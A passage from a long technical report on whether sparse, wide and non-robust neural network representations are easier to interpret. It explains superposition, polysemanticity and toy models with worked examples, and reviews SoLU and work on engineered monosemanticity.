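# Are sparse, large and non-robust representations in neural networks easier to interpret?

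## What the question asks and the terms it uses

A neural network is a program built from many simple units, called neurons, arranged in layers. Each neuron adds up the numbers it receives, using weights set during training, and passes one number on. Interpretability is the study of what those numbers represent and how a network gets from its input to its output. This is difficult partly because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. The obvious remedy is to give each thing its own neuron. That requires a larger network, in which most neurons are inactive at any moment (sparse) and there may be no backup if one fails (non-robust). The question is whether such a network is easier to understand.

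Suppose a toy network has to tell apart pictures of dogs, bridges, violins and clouds. With four neurons, it can use one for each kind of picture. An observer can see that the dog neuron is on for dogs and off otherwise, and can label the whole network in a few minutes. But two neurons are enough, because two on/off switches have four settings. Dog could be on–off, bridge off–on, violin on–on and cloud off–off. One neuron then comes on for dogs and violins and the other for bridges and violins, so neither has a sensible label. The two-neuron network also mistakes a picture of a dog and a bridge together for a violin, because the picture switches both neurons on.

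The example is a simplified version of one in *Distributed Representations* (Olah, 2023), which is borrowed from Thorpe's work on neural codes and uses pictures of coloured shapes. If the four pictures were instead a red circle, a red square, a blue circle and a blue square, two neurons could again represent them, one active for red and one for squares, and both would be easy to interpret. Olah calls this composition, meaning that an object is a combination of independent properties and each property has its own neuron. So a small number of neurons doesn't by itself make a code hard to read, but the code becomes harder to read when unrelated things share neurons.

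### Features, neurons and directions

In this report, a feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "this text is inside a quotation". Researchers have not settled on a definition, however. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) consider three: any function of the input, a property that humans can understand, or a property to which a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron. They lean towards the last and admit that it is slightly circular. It is a bigger problem for the question here, because it assumes that making a network larger produces neurons that each represent one feature. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, instead defines a feature as a structure in the network's activity that predicts a concept and that, when someone alters it, changes behaviour connected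 with that concept.

A neuron is a single hidden unit whose output is one number, its activation. Elhage and colleagues use the word only where the architecture makes individual units special, usually because a nonlinear function acts on each number separately. The common ReLU function, for example, turns every negative number into zero. The residual stream of a transformer, the design behind current language models, is different. It is a running total that the layers read from and add to, and an engineer could rotate its axes, undo the rotation in the weights that follow, and have the same model as before. It therefore may not make sense to ask what one axis of the residual stream means, and there is no guarantee of an answer.

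The activations of a layer with *n* neurons are the coordinates of a point in an *n*-dimensional space, the activation space. A direction in that space is a fixed mix of neurons, so much of this one to so much of that one, and a single neuron is the special case of a mix with one ingredient. Much current work assumes that features are directions. If feature *i* is present with strength xᵢ and has the direction Wᵢ, of length one, then the layer's activity is the sum of all the xᵢWᵢ. To read feature *j*, one projects that activity onto Wⱼ, which gives

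xⱼ + Σ xᵢ (Wᵢ · Wⱼ), summing over every other feature *i*.

The second term is interference, the false signal that active features add to the readout of another feature because their directions overlap. When every feature has its own neuron, the dot products between different features' directions are all zero, so there is no interference. In the two-neuron network, dog lies along (1, 0) and violin along (0.71, 0.71). Their dot product is 0.71, so a dog at full strength adds 0.71 to the readout for violin. Barez and colleagues consider the assumption behind this arithmetic a useful approximation that holds in some settings and has known counterexamples.

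A neuron is monosemantic if it responds to one concept and polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated ones. Superposition means representing more features than there are dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage and colleagues built a toy model to show that it can happen. Polysemanticity is something researchers observe, and superposition is one explanation of it. People often conflate the two, as the essay *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* rightly objects. Features could be at right angles to each other, and so not interfere, but still not line up with individual neurons. Every neuron would then look polysemantic even without superposition. According to Barez and colleagues, superposition remains a hypothesis in large language models.

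### Sparse, large and robust

Feature sparsity is how rarely a feature appears in the data. Few pictures contain violins, for example, regardless of which network processes them. Activation sparsity means that only a small share of a network's units is active on any one input. Bricken (2025) uses "sparse" in this sense for both brains and machines in *Sparse Representations in Artificial and Biological Neural Networks*. Weight sparsity means that most of the weights connecting units are exactly zero. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), who train language models under this constraint in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, warn against confusing weight-sparse models with mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their blocks on each input but are dense by this definition because almost all their weights are nonzero.

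The senses of "sparse" need to be kept apart because they can conflict. Features that rarely occur also rarely occur together, so when data are sparse, a network can use the same neurons for several features with little interference. The result is the opposite of the tidy code that the word "sparse" might suggest. A network can also have very few connections and still have every neuron active. A sparse autoencoder is a second network trained to rewrite a model's activations as a few active entries from a large dictionary. The rewritten version is sparse, but the original activations need not be. An interference weight is a connection between two features that exists only because they share dimensions and that serves no useful function.

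"Large" means more units per feature. This doesn't require more weights, since Gao and colleagues can widen a model while holding the number of nonzero weights constant. It also differs from the "large" in "large language model", because a model with a hundred times the neurons that also represents a hundred times the features has the same number of units per feature.

"Robust" also has several meanings. A code is robust to interference if the readout of one feature stays correct while other features are active. A network is robust to noise and loss if its output stays correct when activations are randomly disturbed or some neurons are removed. It is adversarially robust if its output stays correct when an input changes slightly in the most damaging way. The four-neuron network is very robust to interference but has little robustness to loss, because it can't represent dogs without the dog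 neuron. Its adversarial robustness depends on what makes the dog neuron fire, which the example doesn't specify.

Adversarial training teaches a network to withstand altered inputs by training it on inputs changed to raise its loss, the number that measures its error. Ordinary training minimises the average of L(x, y), the loss on an input x with correct output y, while adversarial training minimises the average of max_δ L(x + δ, y), the highest loss that any permitted alteration δ can produce.

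A non-robust feature is a pattern that predicts the label on ordinary data but can flip when someone makes a small, deliberate change to the input. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) defines this for labels *y* of +1 or −1. A function *f* of the input *x* is useful if the average of y·f(x) is clearly above zero. It is non-robust if that average falls below zero when an adversary makes the worst permitted change to each input.

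They define a "feature" as any function from inputs to numbers, whether or not a network has a neuron or direction for it. A non-robust feature is thus a pattern in the data that is easy to tamper with. The argument that follows uses "non-robust representation" differently, to mean a way of storing features without redundancy.

### The argument in four premises

The case for sparse, large and fragile networks goes roughly like this.

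1. A code with one unit per feature has little interference.
2. A person can read such a code unit by unit.
3. It needs more units than a code in which features share them.
4. It has no spare copies, so a lost unit is a lost feature.

If all of that is true, representations that are easy to interpret will also be large and non-robust.

Separate units don't interfere with each other, almost by definition. Researchers disagree about whether interference is the main reason ordinary neurons are hard to interpret.

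Reading a network unit by unit is much more contentious. *From superposition to sparse codes* (2025) takes the optimistic view that superposed activity is hard to interpret directly and that sparse codes may line up better with human concepts. *Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, says that if every neuron held one feature, understanding a network would be as tractable as characterising all its neurons and their connections. That would still be a lot of work in a network with millions of neurons. Barez and colleagues explicitly allow that a neuron may also stand for a coherent concept that has no human name. A neuron may also track a simple quantity that the reader doesn't expect. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of a layer that must multiply two numbers, x and y. Since xy = ((x + y)² − (x − y)²)/4, a natural solution has some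 neurons tracking x + y and others tracking x − y. The layer has plenty of room for two quantities, yet someone looking for an *x* neuron and a *y* neuron will find neither.

If a network has more features than neurons, some features have to share neurons. A larger network can have enough neurons to give each feature its own, but size alone doesn't ensure that it will. *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025) argues that a given computation has many more encodings in which features share neurons than encodings with one neuron per feature, so training may well settle on one with sharing even when the network has enough neurons to avoid it.

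The premise about spare copies looks the weakest. It is true of a network with exactly one neuron per feature, but a network could use three times as many neurons and keep three for dogs, each as readable as one. Marshall and Kirchner (2024), in *Understanding polysemanticity in neural networks through coding theory*, consider dropout, a training technique that switches off neurons at random. In their scheme, a one-to-one code and a tightly packed superposition code both lose information when neurons drop out, and only a code with built-in redundancy can recover it. On that account, the trade-off is between redundancy and capacity. They do expect noise to push networks away from monosemantic neurons, because spreading a feature across neurons is one way to protect it, but they leave open whether such activity is harder to read when one looks at a whole layer at once. They also conjecture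 that the most efficient codes, which have no redundancy, are the least interpretable, which would mean that fragile codes tend to be harder to interpret.

### What counts as easier to interpret

One way to measure interpretability is to ask people. *Representation as a Bottleneck for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) has raters score explanations from one to five on seven qualities, including comprehensibility, usefulness, trustworthiness and faithfulness. An explanation is faithful if it describes what the model really computes, rather than a different computation with the same output. Raters probably can't judge this from the explanation alone, so their faithfulness scores likely reflect how plausible it sounds.

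A second approach uses language models instead of people. A language model reads passages on which a unit is active and describes what they have in common, and then a model predicts the unit's activity from the description. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026) adds a last step that combines the scores of single features into one score for the whole set. Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, describes the usual forms of the prediction test. In simulation, the model estimates the activation at every token (a word or piece of a word), and the score is the correlation between these estimates and the true values. In detection, the model judges whether a passage contains what the description names, and in fuzzing, it judges whether marked tokens are instances of it.

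These tests need passages on which the unit does not fire as well as ones on which it does, because activating examples alone cannot show that a description is specific (*DECODE*, 2026). *DECODE* also collects three descriptions per feature and three scores per description, and checks whether they agree. Chen has a more basic worry. If the software that prepares the test centers every passage on the unit's peak activity, a rule that always picks the middle token can score well without using the description. Chen would count a score as evidence about a description only if it beats every rule that ignores the description and a shuffled description does not.

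A circuit is the subset of units and connections that carries out one behaviour. To measure circuit size, Gao and colleagues look for the smallest circuit that still performs a task to a set standard. They do this by ablation, which means replacing a unit's activation with its average and checking whether performance suffers. (Other researchers replace it with zero.) They then count the remaining connections and take the geometric mean over a set of tasks. The reasoning is that a network should be easier to understand if a small, separate part of it carries out each behaviour, though Gao and colleagues call circuit size "only a proxy for interpretability".

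Finally, some tests measure whether people can predict what activates a unit. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (2023), participants study images that strongly activate a unit and then pick which of two new images also strongly activates it. The share of correct answers is the unit's interpretability score. Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026), in *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, object that people can pass by elimination. If one of the two new images shows corn, for example, people only need to see that the unit does not respond to corn. Colin and colleagues instead ask people to click where the feature fires in a new image and, separately, to describe the feature in words. A feature might be easy to locate but hard to describe, or the reverse. They also record people's confidence, since someone can be sure of a wrong label.

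These measures need not all agree. Descriptions and human predictions assess one unit at a time, while circuit size measures how much of the network a task uses. A network might use thousands of neurons for the simplest task even if every neuron had a perfect label, and a circuit might have only five neurons but none that anyone can label. This matters to the case for one neuron per feature, because splitting up shared neurons makes each one easier to label but leaves more of them to follow. Faithfulness is also distinct from human interpretability. Barez and colleagues want researchers to check it separately, along with completeness, stability and causal validity, and they complain that current practice rewards explanations for being persuasive.

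## How networks pack features together and why that makes them hard to read

Researchers can't easily check whether rare features can share neurons with little interference in a real network, because nobody has a list of the features it represents. Elhage and colleagues therefore invented the features themselves and trained networks small enough that they could inspect every weight.

### The toy model

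The input is a list of *n* numbers, x₁ to xₙ, and each number is one feature. A feature is absent (zero) with probability S, and otherwise its strength is a random number between 0 and 1. The network has to squeeze this list into a smaller number of dimensions, *m*, and then rebuild it:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b)

W is a table of weights with *m* rows and *n* columns. Column *i*, written Wᵢ, is the direction for feature *i*. To read a feature back, the network projects *h* onto that same direction, adds a learned constant bᵢ (the bias) and turns any negative result into zero. Training minimises the average over inputs of

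Σ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²,

where the importance Iᵢ sets how much an error on feature *i* counts. In a network that tells dog breeds apart, for example, a floppy-ear feature would have high importance.

This version of the model is only about directions. It applies no nonlinear function to *h*, so the axes of *h* aren't neurons in the strict sense. A second version, described below, includes neurons.

For comparison, Elhage and colleagues also consider the same network without the ReLU. Its loss behaves roughly like the sum of two parts:

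Σ Iᵢ (1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ Iⱼ (Wⱼ · Wᵢ)², with the second sum over all pairs *i* ≠ *j*.

The first part penalizes leaving features out, and the second penalizes interference. A purely linear network never does better by representing more than *m* features, however rare they are. The best solution keeps the *m* most important ones at right angles to each other and drops the rest.

The ReLU can remove some of these false signals. Suppose that only feature *i* is present, at full strength. The false signal at feature *j* is then Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ, and if that is negative, the ReLU sets it to zero. So two features whose directions are more than 90 degrees apart don't interfere with each other as long as only one feature is present at a time. A slightly negative bias also removes the false signals from small positive overlaps. When several features are present together, false signals can add up, and they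 also distort the outputs for features that are present.

### What happens as features become rarer

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, a survey of the subject, work it out for features that are simply on or off, each with probability *p* of being on. The network can give the features opposite directions, so that h = x₁ − x₂, and read them back as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). This is exactly right unless both are on. In that case they cancel, *h* is zero, and the network misses both. The expected squared error is 2p². Alternatively, the network can give the whole dimension to the first feature and always answer zero for the second, which has an expected error of *p*. Sharing wins whenever *p* is below one half. For features present on 1% of inputs it wins by a factor of fifty, since the errors are 0.0002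 and 0.01. (If the network answered with the second feature's average instead of zero, the break-even point would fall to one third.)

Elhage and colleagues trained networks of this size over a grid, varying how often both features occurred and how important the second was relative to the first. The networks either dropped the second feature, gave it the dimension to itself, or had the two features share the dimension by pointing in opposite directions. The boundaries between these outcomes were sharp, so the researchers call the shift a phase change. They supported this by calculating the loss of each candidate solution and found that the one with the lowest loss switches abruptly as frequency and importance vary.

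Some of the details depend on the set-up. Tom McGrath of DeepMind replicated the experiment and exactly solved a version without biases. He found another outcome, in which two common and important features end up with nearly the same direction, and he also found that one of the boundaries is gradual. Kshitij Sachan of Redwood Research found that the map of outcomes looks quite different with other activation functions.

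A network with two dimensions and five features of unequal importance represents more of the features as they become rarer. When all the features are always present, the network gives the two most important a dimension each and drops the other three. When each feature is absent 80% of the time, it represents four of them as two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90%, it represents all five, arranged as a pentagon.

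Whether a feature shares a dimension depends on its importance as well as its rarity. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks (2022)* models each feature as having a share of a dimension, between zero and one, and the shares can't add up to more than the number of dimensions. Many features get either nothing or a full dimension, depending on how much they matter to the loss. In the paper's model, partial shares are optimal only for features whose values x are "spiky" enough, meaning that the average of x⁴ divided by the square of the average of x² is more than 3. For a feature that is +1 or −1 with total probability *p*, and otherwise zero, this ratio is 1/*p*, so sharing is optimal only if the feature is absent more than two thirds of the time.

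These networks are tiny, but in *Emergent phases of superposition*, Guo, Liu and Gore (2026) trained the same model with 10,000 equally important features, an average of 50 of which were present in each input. In a narrow network, the features split into two groups, one well represented and one ignored, although nothing in the data distinguished them. As the network got wider, the represented group grew smoothly until it included every feature. Beyond that critical width, the error fell roughly in inverse proportion to the width.

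Their networks always represented more features than they had dimensions, and the number of features per dimension was highest near the critical width. So up to that point, widening a network increases its features proportionally faster than its dimensions. A somewhat wider network may therefore not be easier to read, because its features could well be more crowded.

### Five features in two dimensions

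The pentagon is small enough to check by hand. It has five directions of length one, spaced 72 degrees apart and numbered in order around a circle. Neighbours have an overlap (dot product) of 0.309, and directions two steps apart have an overlap of −0.809. In this example, every bias is −0.309, just enough to cancel the signal from one neighbour, and any feature present has strength 1.

| Features present | Readout 1 | Readout 2 | Readout 3 | Readout 4 | Readout 5 |
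|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.691 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 3 | 0 | 0.309 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| All five | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When only feature 1 is active, its readout is 1 − 0.309 = 0.691. Its neighbours get 0.309 − 0.309 = 0, and the other two are well below zero, so the ReLU sets them to zero. Feature 1's readout is a little weak, but it is the only one above zero, so it is clear which feature is active.

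When features 1 and 3 are both present, each gets 1 − 0.809 − 0.309 = −0.118, which the ReLU turns into zero, so neither appears in the output. Feature 2 lies between them and gets 0.309 + 0.309 − 0.309 = 0.309, although it is absent. When all five features are present, their directions cancel and the network is in the same state as when none are, so no method of reading that state could tell the two inputs apart.

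How much this matters depends on how often features occur together. If five features are each independently present 10% of the time, two or more are present on 8.1% of inputs. If each is present 1% of the time, the figure is 0.1%. That drop is partly because most inputs are then empty, but combinations also become rarer among inputs with at least one feature, falling from about one in five to one in fifty.

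Elhage and colleagues found that training makes the pentagon's directions slightly longer than one, which makes up for the signal lost to the negative bias. A length of about 1.2 with a bias of −0.447 would restore a lone feature to 1. It would also raise the false reading of feature 2 from 0.309 to 0.447, so the common case becomes more accurate and the rare one less so.

The table also shows that the neighbouring features 1 and 2 are read back perfectly when they occur together, better than either is alone. This fits what Elhage and colleagues found when they made some features occur together. Training put those features at right angles if there was room and side by side if there wasn't, and it merged them into one when space was very tight. Features that never occurred together tended to end up pointing in opposite directions. The features that interfere with each other are therefore mostly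 ones that rarely occur together. That may partly explain why real neurons respond to such seemingly unrelated things. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of neurons in vision models that respond to both poetry and dice.

The pentagon was one of several regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues measured the share of a dimension that each feature gets as

Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ (Ŵᵢ · Wⱼ)²,

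where Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ rescaled to length one and the sum includes the feature itself. For the pentagon this is 1/2.5, or two fifths of a dimension each. In a network with 400 equal features and 30 dimensions, the shares clustered at such fractions: one half for opposite pairs, two thirds for triangles and three quarters for tetrahedra. They suspected that this was "too elegant to be true" of real networks, and thought it at least partly a quirk of the toy model. The case for packing doesn't depend on these shapes. It only needs overlap to be cheap when features are rare.

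### Why rare features and quiet neurons pull in opposite directions

The second version of the toy model applies a ReLU to each hidden unit, so its hidden units are real neurons. Features can now be negative, and the model's task is to output the absolute value of each one. It computes h = ReLU(W₁x), then y = ReLU(W₂h + b). Since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), a simple solution uses two neurons for each feature.

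In a network with 100 features of unequal importance and only 40 neurons, the amount of mixing depended on how often features occurred. When features were present on all inputs, or on 30% of them, every neuron served a single feature. At 10%, a few neurons were slightly mixed. At 3%, a small number were heavily mixed, mostly with unimportant features, and at 0.1% all neurons were heavily mixed. One network could contain both single-feature and mixed neurons, and the single-feature neurons tended to hold the most important features.

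Rare features lead to neurons that each respond to several features, and real data probably contains many rare features. For example, Elhage and colleagues suggest that a language model may store information about researchers like them, who are mentioned in well under one token in a million. They also note that in InceptionV1, an image classifier, later layers have more of these "polysemantic" neurons and plausibly detect rarer things. This is consistent with the toy model but doesn't really test it.

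People who propose sparsity as a cure for packing mean activation sparsity. Suppose ten unrelated features each occur on 1% of inputs. A neuron that responds to one of them is active 1% of the time, while a neuron that responds to all ten is active nearly 10% of the time. A rule that limits how often neurons fire therefore discourages packing. Elhage and colleagues report that a penalty on total hidden activity removes superposition from their toy models but raises the loss.

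### How many dimensions are enough

Compressed sensing is the branch of mathematics that deals with recovering a long list of numbers from a short set of measurements. This is possible if nearly all the numbers in the list are zero. When at most *k* out of *n* features are active, the number of dimensions needed is of the order of

m ≈ k log(n/k).

With a million features, 100 of them active at once, and the unknown constant set to one, the formula gives about 920 dimensions. Doubling the total number of features raises this only to about 990, but doubling the number active at once raises it to about 1,700. The number of dimensions needed therefore depends mostly on how many features are active at the same time.

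Elhage and colleagues prove a version of this limit for the toy model. If the network reconstructs every such input accurately, and W satisfies a technical condition (roughly, that it preserves the lengths of sparse vectors), then *m* must be at least of this order. In their data each feature is present with a fixed probability, so adding features also raises the average number that are active. The number of features can then grow only in proportion to the number of dimensions. With the constant again set to one, the limit is about 22 features per dimension if each is present 1% of the time, and about 145 if each is present 0.1% of the time. The critical width that Guo and colleagues found, at which a trained network begins to represent every feature, follows the same formula with *k* replaced by the average number of active features.

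The usual compressed sensing guarantee assumes a decoder that solves a new optimisation problem for each input to find the sparsest list that could have produced *h*. A neural network layer can only compute weighted sums and apply a simple nonlinearity. If one fixed weighted sum per feature has to work for every combination of *k* active features, the layer's width must grow almost as fast as k², according to results that Shi and colleagues review. Ten times as many active features would need nearly a hundred times the width. The compressed sensing formula is therefore best taken as an upper limit on how many features a layer can pack in, and real layers may hold far fewer.

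The guarantee also covers only recovery, meaning that someone who knows W can work out which features were active and how strongly. Nobody knows W for a trained language model, so people have to estimate it from the activity, which is a harder problem that the guarantee doesn't cover. *From superposition to sparse codes* calls the assumption of a known W unrealistic, and adds that simple sparse autoencoders fall short of the best possible recovery even where recovery is theoretically possible.

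Even perfect recovery of the features would produce only a list of numbers without labels. *From superposition to sparse codes* assumes that true features are easier to interpret than mixtures of them, and proposes checking the recovered features with a separate measure of interpretability. The assumption is reasonable for features such as elephants and pink balls, but less obviously right for a network that multiplies two numbers by tracking their sum and difference.

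### Why packing gets in the way of reading

In the pentagon, feature 1 has coordinates (1, 0), feature 2 has (0.31, 0.95) and feature 5 has (0.31, −0.95). A value of 0.31 on the first axis could mean feature 2, feature 5 or a weakly active feature 1. Neither axis has a meaning of its own, so you have to read them together. That's easy with two axes, but forty on/off neurons have about a trillion joint patterns, too many for anyone to label.

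But the large number of patterns can't be the whole explanation. Forty neurons that each track one independent property also have about a trillion joint patterns, yet forty labels are enough to read them all. Olah explains the difference by distinguishing composition from superposition. For example, sixteen objects made from four shapes in four colours could be represented by several codes. One uses sixteen neurons, one per object. A second uses eight, one for each colour and one for each shape, and represents an object by combining two of them. A third uses four neurons and assigns each object one of the sixteen on/off patterns.

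The eight-neuron code is an example of composition. A reader can interpret it with eight labels, which would still work if objects could have several colours. The four-neuron code is the most extreme form of superposition. To interpret it, a reader needs a table with sixteen entries, because most of the colours and shapes can't be picked out by any weighted sum of the four neurons. This code also can't represent two objects at once, or anything in between two objects.

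Composition can also make pairs of objects ambiguous. A red circle beside a blue square activates the same four of the eight neurons as a red square beside a blue circle. The sixteen-neuron code distinguishes these pairs, and it lets a later neuron respond to any selection of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not white circles or black triangles. Using one neuron per object is the most flexible arrangement, but it also requires the most neurons.

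Olah sees the two strategies as competing for the same space. A layer of *m* on/off neurons has 2ᵐ patterns. It can use them for *m* properties that combine freely, or for up to 2ᵐ items that never occur together, but not both. Sparse features allow a compromise, because if only a few features occur at once, most of the patterns needed for free combination go unused, and the layer can use them to represent other features.

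The toy model learns this compromise, which is considerably easier to read than the four-neuron code. Each feature still has one direction, which means the same thing in every combination, apart from interference. A reader with the list of directions would have *n* things to understand instead of 2ᵐ patterns. So the argument from exponential growth applies to someone who looks at neurons without knowing the directions, but it doesn't show that packed networks are unreadable in principle.

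Without that list, basic methods become unreliable. Researchers often look for a feature with a linear probe, a weighted sum fitted to predict whether the feature is present. In the example with two features in one dimension, the best linear probe explains only half of the variation in either feature, however rare the features are, while the ReLU readout explains nearly all of it. Shi and colleagues conclude that a low probe score doesn't show that a feature is missing. Researchers can also detect a feature that isn't there. Someone looking for deception might compare a model's activity with its activity on known deceptive examples, but Elhage and colleagues warn that unrelated features can make the two look alike because their directions overlap.

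Weights between shared neurons are also hard to read, because each one combines the connections of many pairs of features, and some of those connections are interference weights. Elhage and colleagues say that the early successes in tracing circuits through image classifiers were possible only because the weights connected neurons with one meaning each. They care about this because a complete list of features would be a start towards showing that a model contains no circuit for some harmful behaviour, and a partial list would be much less useful for that.

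### A small network that imitates a larger one

Elhage and colleagues suggest that the networks people train are "noisily simulating larger, highly sparse networks". This larger network would have one neuron per feature, with most neurons inactive on any given input. The real network approximates it with fewer neurons and some noise. If they are right, a readable version of the network exists at least as a description, and researchers could try to train it directly or reconstruct it from the trained network.

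The small network must compute with features, as well as store them, while they share neurons. Elhage and colleagues traced how it does this in the absolute-value experiment. One neuron takes in feature A with weight 2 and feature B with weight −½, and sends its output to A's answer with weight ½ and to B's answer with weight 2. When A is 1 and B is 0, the neuron's activation is 2. It correctly adds 1 to A's answer, but it also adds 4 to B's, which should be 0. When A is 0 and B is −1, the activation is ½, which correctly adds 1 to B's answer and only ¼ to A's. Nearly all of the interference therefore falls on B's answer. A second neuron strongly suppresses B's answer whenever A is positive, and the final ReLU turns the resulting negative number into zero.

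The second neuron would be hard to interpret on its own because it does not represent anything in the input. It corrects errors that another neuron introduces. The larger imagined network would not have these errors, so it would not need this neuron.

It is less clear how far this picture extends. Shi and colleagues review a theoretical result showing that computing features can require a much wider network than storing them. The result concerns network designs flexible enough to compute any chosen list of N simple combinations, each true when two particular features are both present. If the depth and the precision of the weights are fixed, the width must grow at least as fast as the square root of N. Storing the N answers, when only a few are ever true at once, takes a width that grows only with the logarithm of N. For a million combinations, ignoring constants, computing takes about a thousand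 dimensions and storing takes about twenty, so a layer may hold far more features than it could have computed.

Training doesn't always find such solutions. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment in which Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply a ReLU separately to each of 100 features. The network did better than one that handles 50 features perfectly and ignores the rest, which suggested that the features were sharing neurons. Bhagat and colleagues then showed that the task had accidentally included some linear mixing of the features, and that the advantage disappeared once they removed the mixing. When Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim trained a network on the corrected task with ordinary squared error, it handled half the features and ignored the other half.

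Raising the error to the fourth power, which penalises large mistakes more heavily, brought sharing back. Each feature used five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron served ten to twelve features. So networks can compute with shared neurons, but whether they did so in this task depended on what the training penalised. In the storage experiments, ordinary squared error was enough to produce packing.

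### Neurons that mix features without packing

Even if a network has enough room for its features and no superposition, its neurons may be hard to read, because features at right angles to each other need not line up with neurons. For example, rotating two neuron-aligned features by 45 degrees makes both neurons respond to both features, although reversing the rotation fully separates them again.

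Rotation is most plausible where nothing favours the axes, as in a transformer's residual stream. In a layer with a ReLU on each unit, lining features up with neurons has some benefit during training, and this alignment appeared in the second toy model when features were common. But the benefit is small for rare features, as *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* points out. If two features each occur independently on one input in a thousand, they occur together on one in a million. A neuron that confuses them only when both are present adds almost nothing to the loss, so random variation in training may well outweigh the benefit of separating them.

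Chance early in training is more troublesome because it can mix features even when the network has enough neurons to separate them. Lecomte and colleagues studied simplified networks with at least as many neurons as features. Because the weights start out random, each feature activates one neuron slightly more strongly than the others, and occasionally two features activate the same neuron most strongly. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) describes how regularisation (a penalty that discourages large weights or activations) or noise can then align both features with that neuron, and how further training reinforces the overlap. According to *Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024), a constant fraction of these collisions produces a polysemantic neuron, even when neurons outnumber features.

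Features could share neurons by chance even in a network with many more neurons than features. If 100 features were each assigned at random to one of 1,000 neurons, about five pairs of features would share a neuron. Getting the expected number of pairs below one would take about 5,000 neurons. The number of neurons needed to avoid this sharing by chance grows roughly with the square of the number of features.

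*Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* lists other possible causes of polysemantic neurons. A network may use one neuron for a weighted combination of two correlated properties, and datasets contain many correlations that people don't notice. It may also memorise arbitrary facts in something like a lookup table, with no meaningful features behind the patterns. The essay doesn't demonstrate polysemantic neurons without superposition in a real model, and it still attributes a substantial part of the observed polysemanticity to superposition. Shi and colleagues are more cautious, saying that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes in a trained model.

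These causes have different remedies. A rotation is the easiest to fix, because a researcher who finds the right axes can undo it mathematically without changing the network. Preventing chance collisions would require changing how training starts or what it penalises, and adding neurons would reduce them only slowly. Only packing forces a choice between a larger network, fewer features and some overlap.

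## Widening networks and making their activations sparser

The most direct way to deal with packing is to discourage it during training, so that features get their own neurons. Researchers have tried this by making neurons compete to be active and by adding more neurons.

### Making neurons compete

An early attempt came from the AI company Anthropic in June 2022, shortly before its toy model of superposition. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, changed the activation function in a transformer's feedforward layers, the parts that contain its neurons. An ordinary activation function, such as ReLU, treats each neuron separately. Theirs depends on the whole layer:

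SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

Here *x* is the list of inputs to the neurons. Softmax turns these inputs into positive shares that add up to one, and neuron *i*'s share is exp(xᵢ) divided by the sum of exp(xⱼ) over all neurons. The function multiplies each input by its share, so a strongly active neuron suppresses the others.

Suppose a layer has four neurons. A feature that sits on one of them, with inputs (4, 0, 0, 0), gives outputs of about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). If the network spreads the same feature evenly, the inputs are (2, 2, 2, 2), a vector of the same length, but the outputs are only (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). Spreading the feature out loses three quarters of the signal, so training favors putting each feature on one neuron.

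On its own, the new function made models perform like ordinary models 30–50% smaller. The researchers then followed the function with layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. This restored performance to the level of ordinary models, for models of up to 50 billion parameters.

Some of the researchers rated neurons without knowing which model each came from. They spent a minute or two per neuron reading passages that activated it strongly, and called it interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with 1 to 40 layers, the share of interpretable neurons rose from about 35% to about 60%. In the largest model, with 64 layers, it rose only from 33% to 42%. They rated 60 neurons from each model, so this last difference is about five neurons and could easily be chance. They suggest the smaller rise may also be because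 neurons in larger models represent more sophisticated concepts, which people may not recognise in two minutes.

The normalisation step can undo the suppression. It scales up a layer's activity when all its neurons are only weakly active, so a feature spread thinly over many neurons can regain its strength if no feature with its own neuron is active. To check for this, one researcher took a neuron that seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right" and sorted about a thousand examples by hand. After normalisation, many more of the examples that activated it weakly were unrelated to those words. His check was informal and not blinded. Elhage and colleagues concluded that their method probably makes some features easier to read while hiding others. They also took the fall and recovery in performance as circumstantial evidence that real models benefit from superposition.

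They later became more pessimistic about the ratings too. Strong activations only show whether a neuron has one meaning when it is very active, and further experiments made them doubt that these are a good guide to what its weaker activations mean. The rise from 35% to 60% is therefore good evidence that more neurons had a clear main meaning, but not that those neurons had only one meaning.

### More neurons for the same features

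Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022), in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, avoided the rating problem by making up the features themselves. They used 512 features, each present in one input in 64, so an average input contained eight. A fixed random matrix compressed these into 64 numbers, and a network with one hidden layer had to recover the original features. They could vary the number of neurons in that layer without changing the number of features.

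They scored each neuron by activating each feature separately and dividing the neuron's largest response by the sum of its responses. A neuron that responds to only one feature scores 1, and one that responds equally to four features scores 0.25. They generally called a neuron monosemantic if it scored above 0.999.

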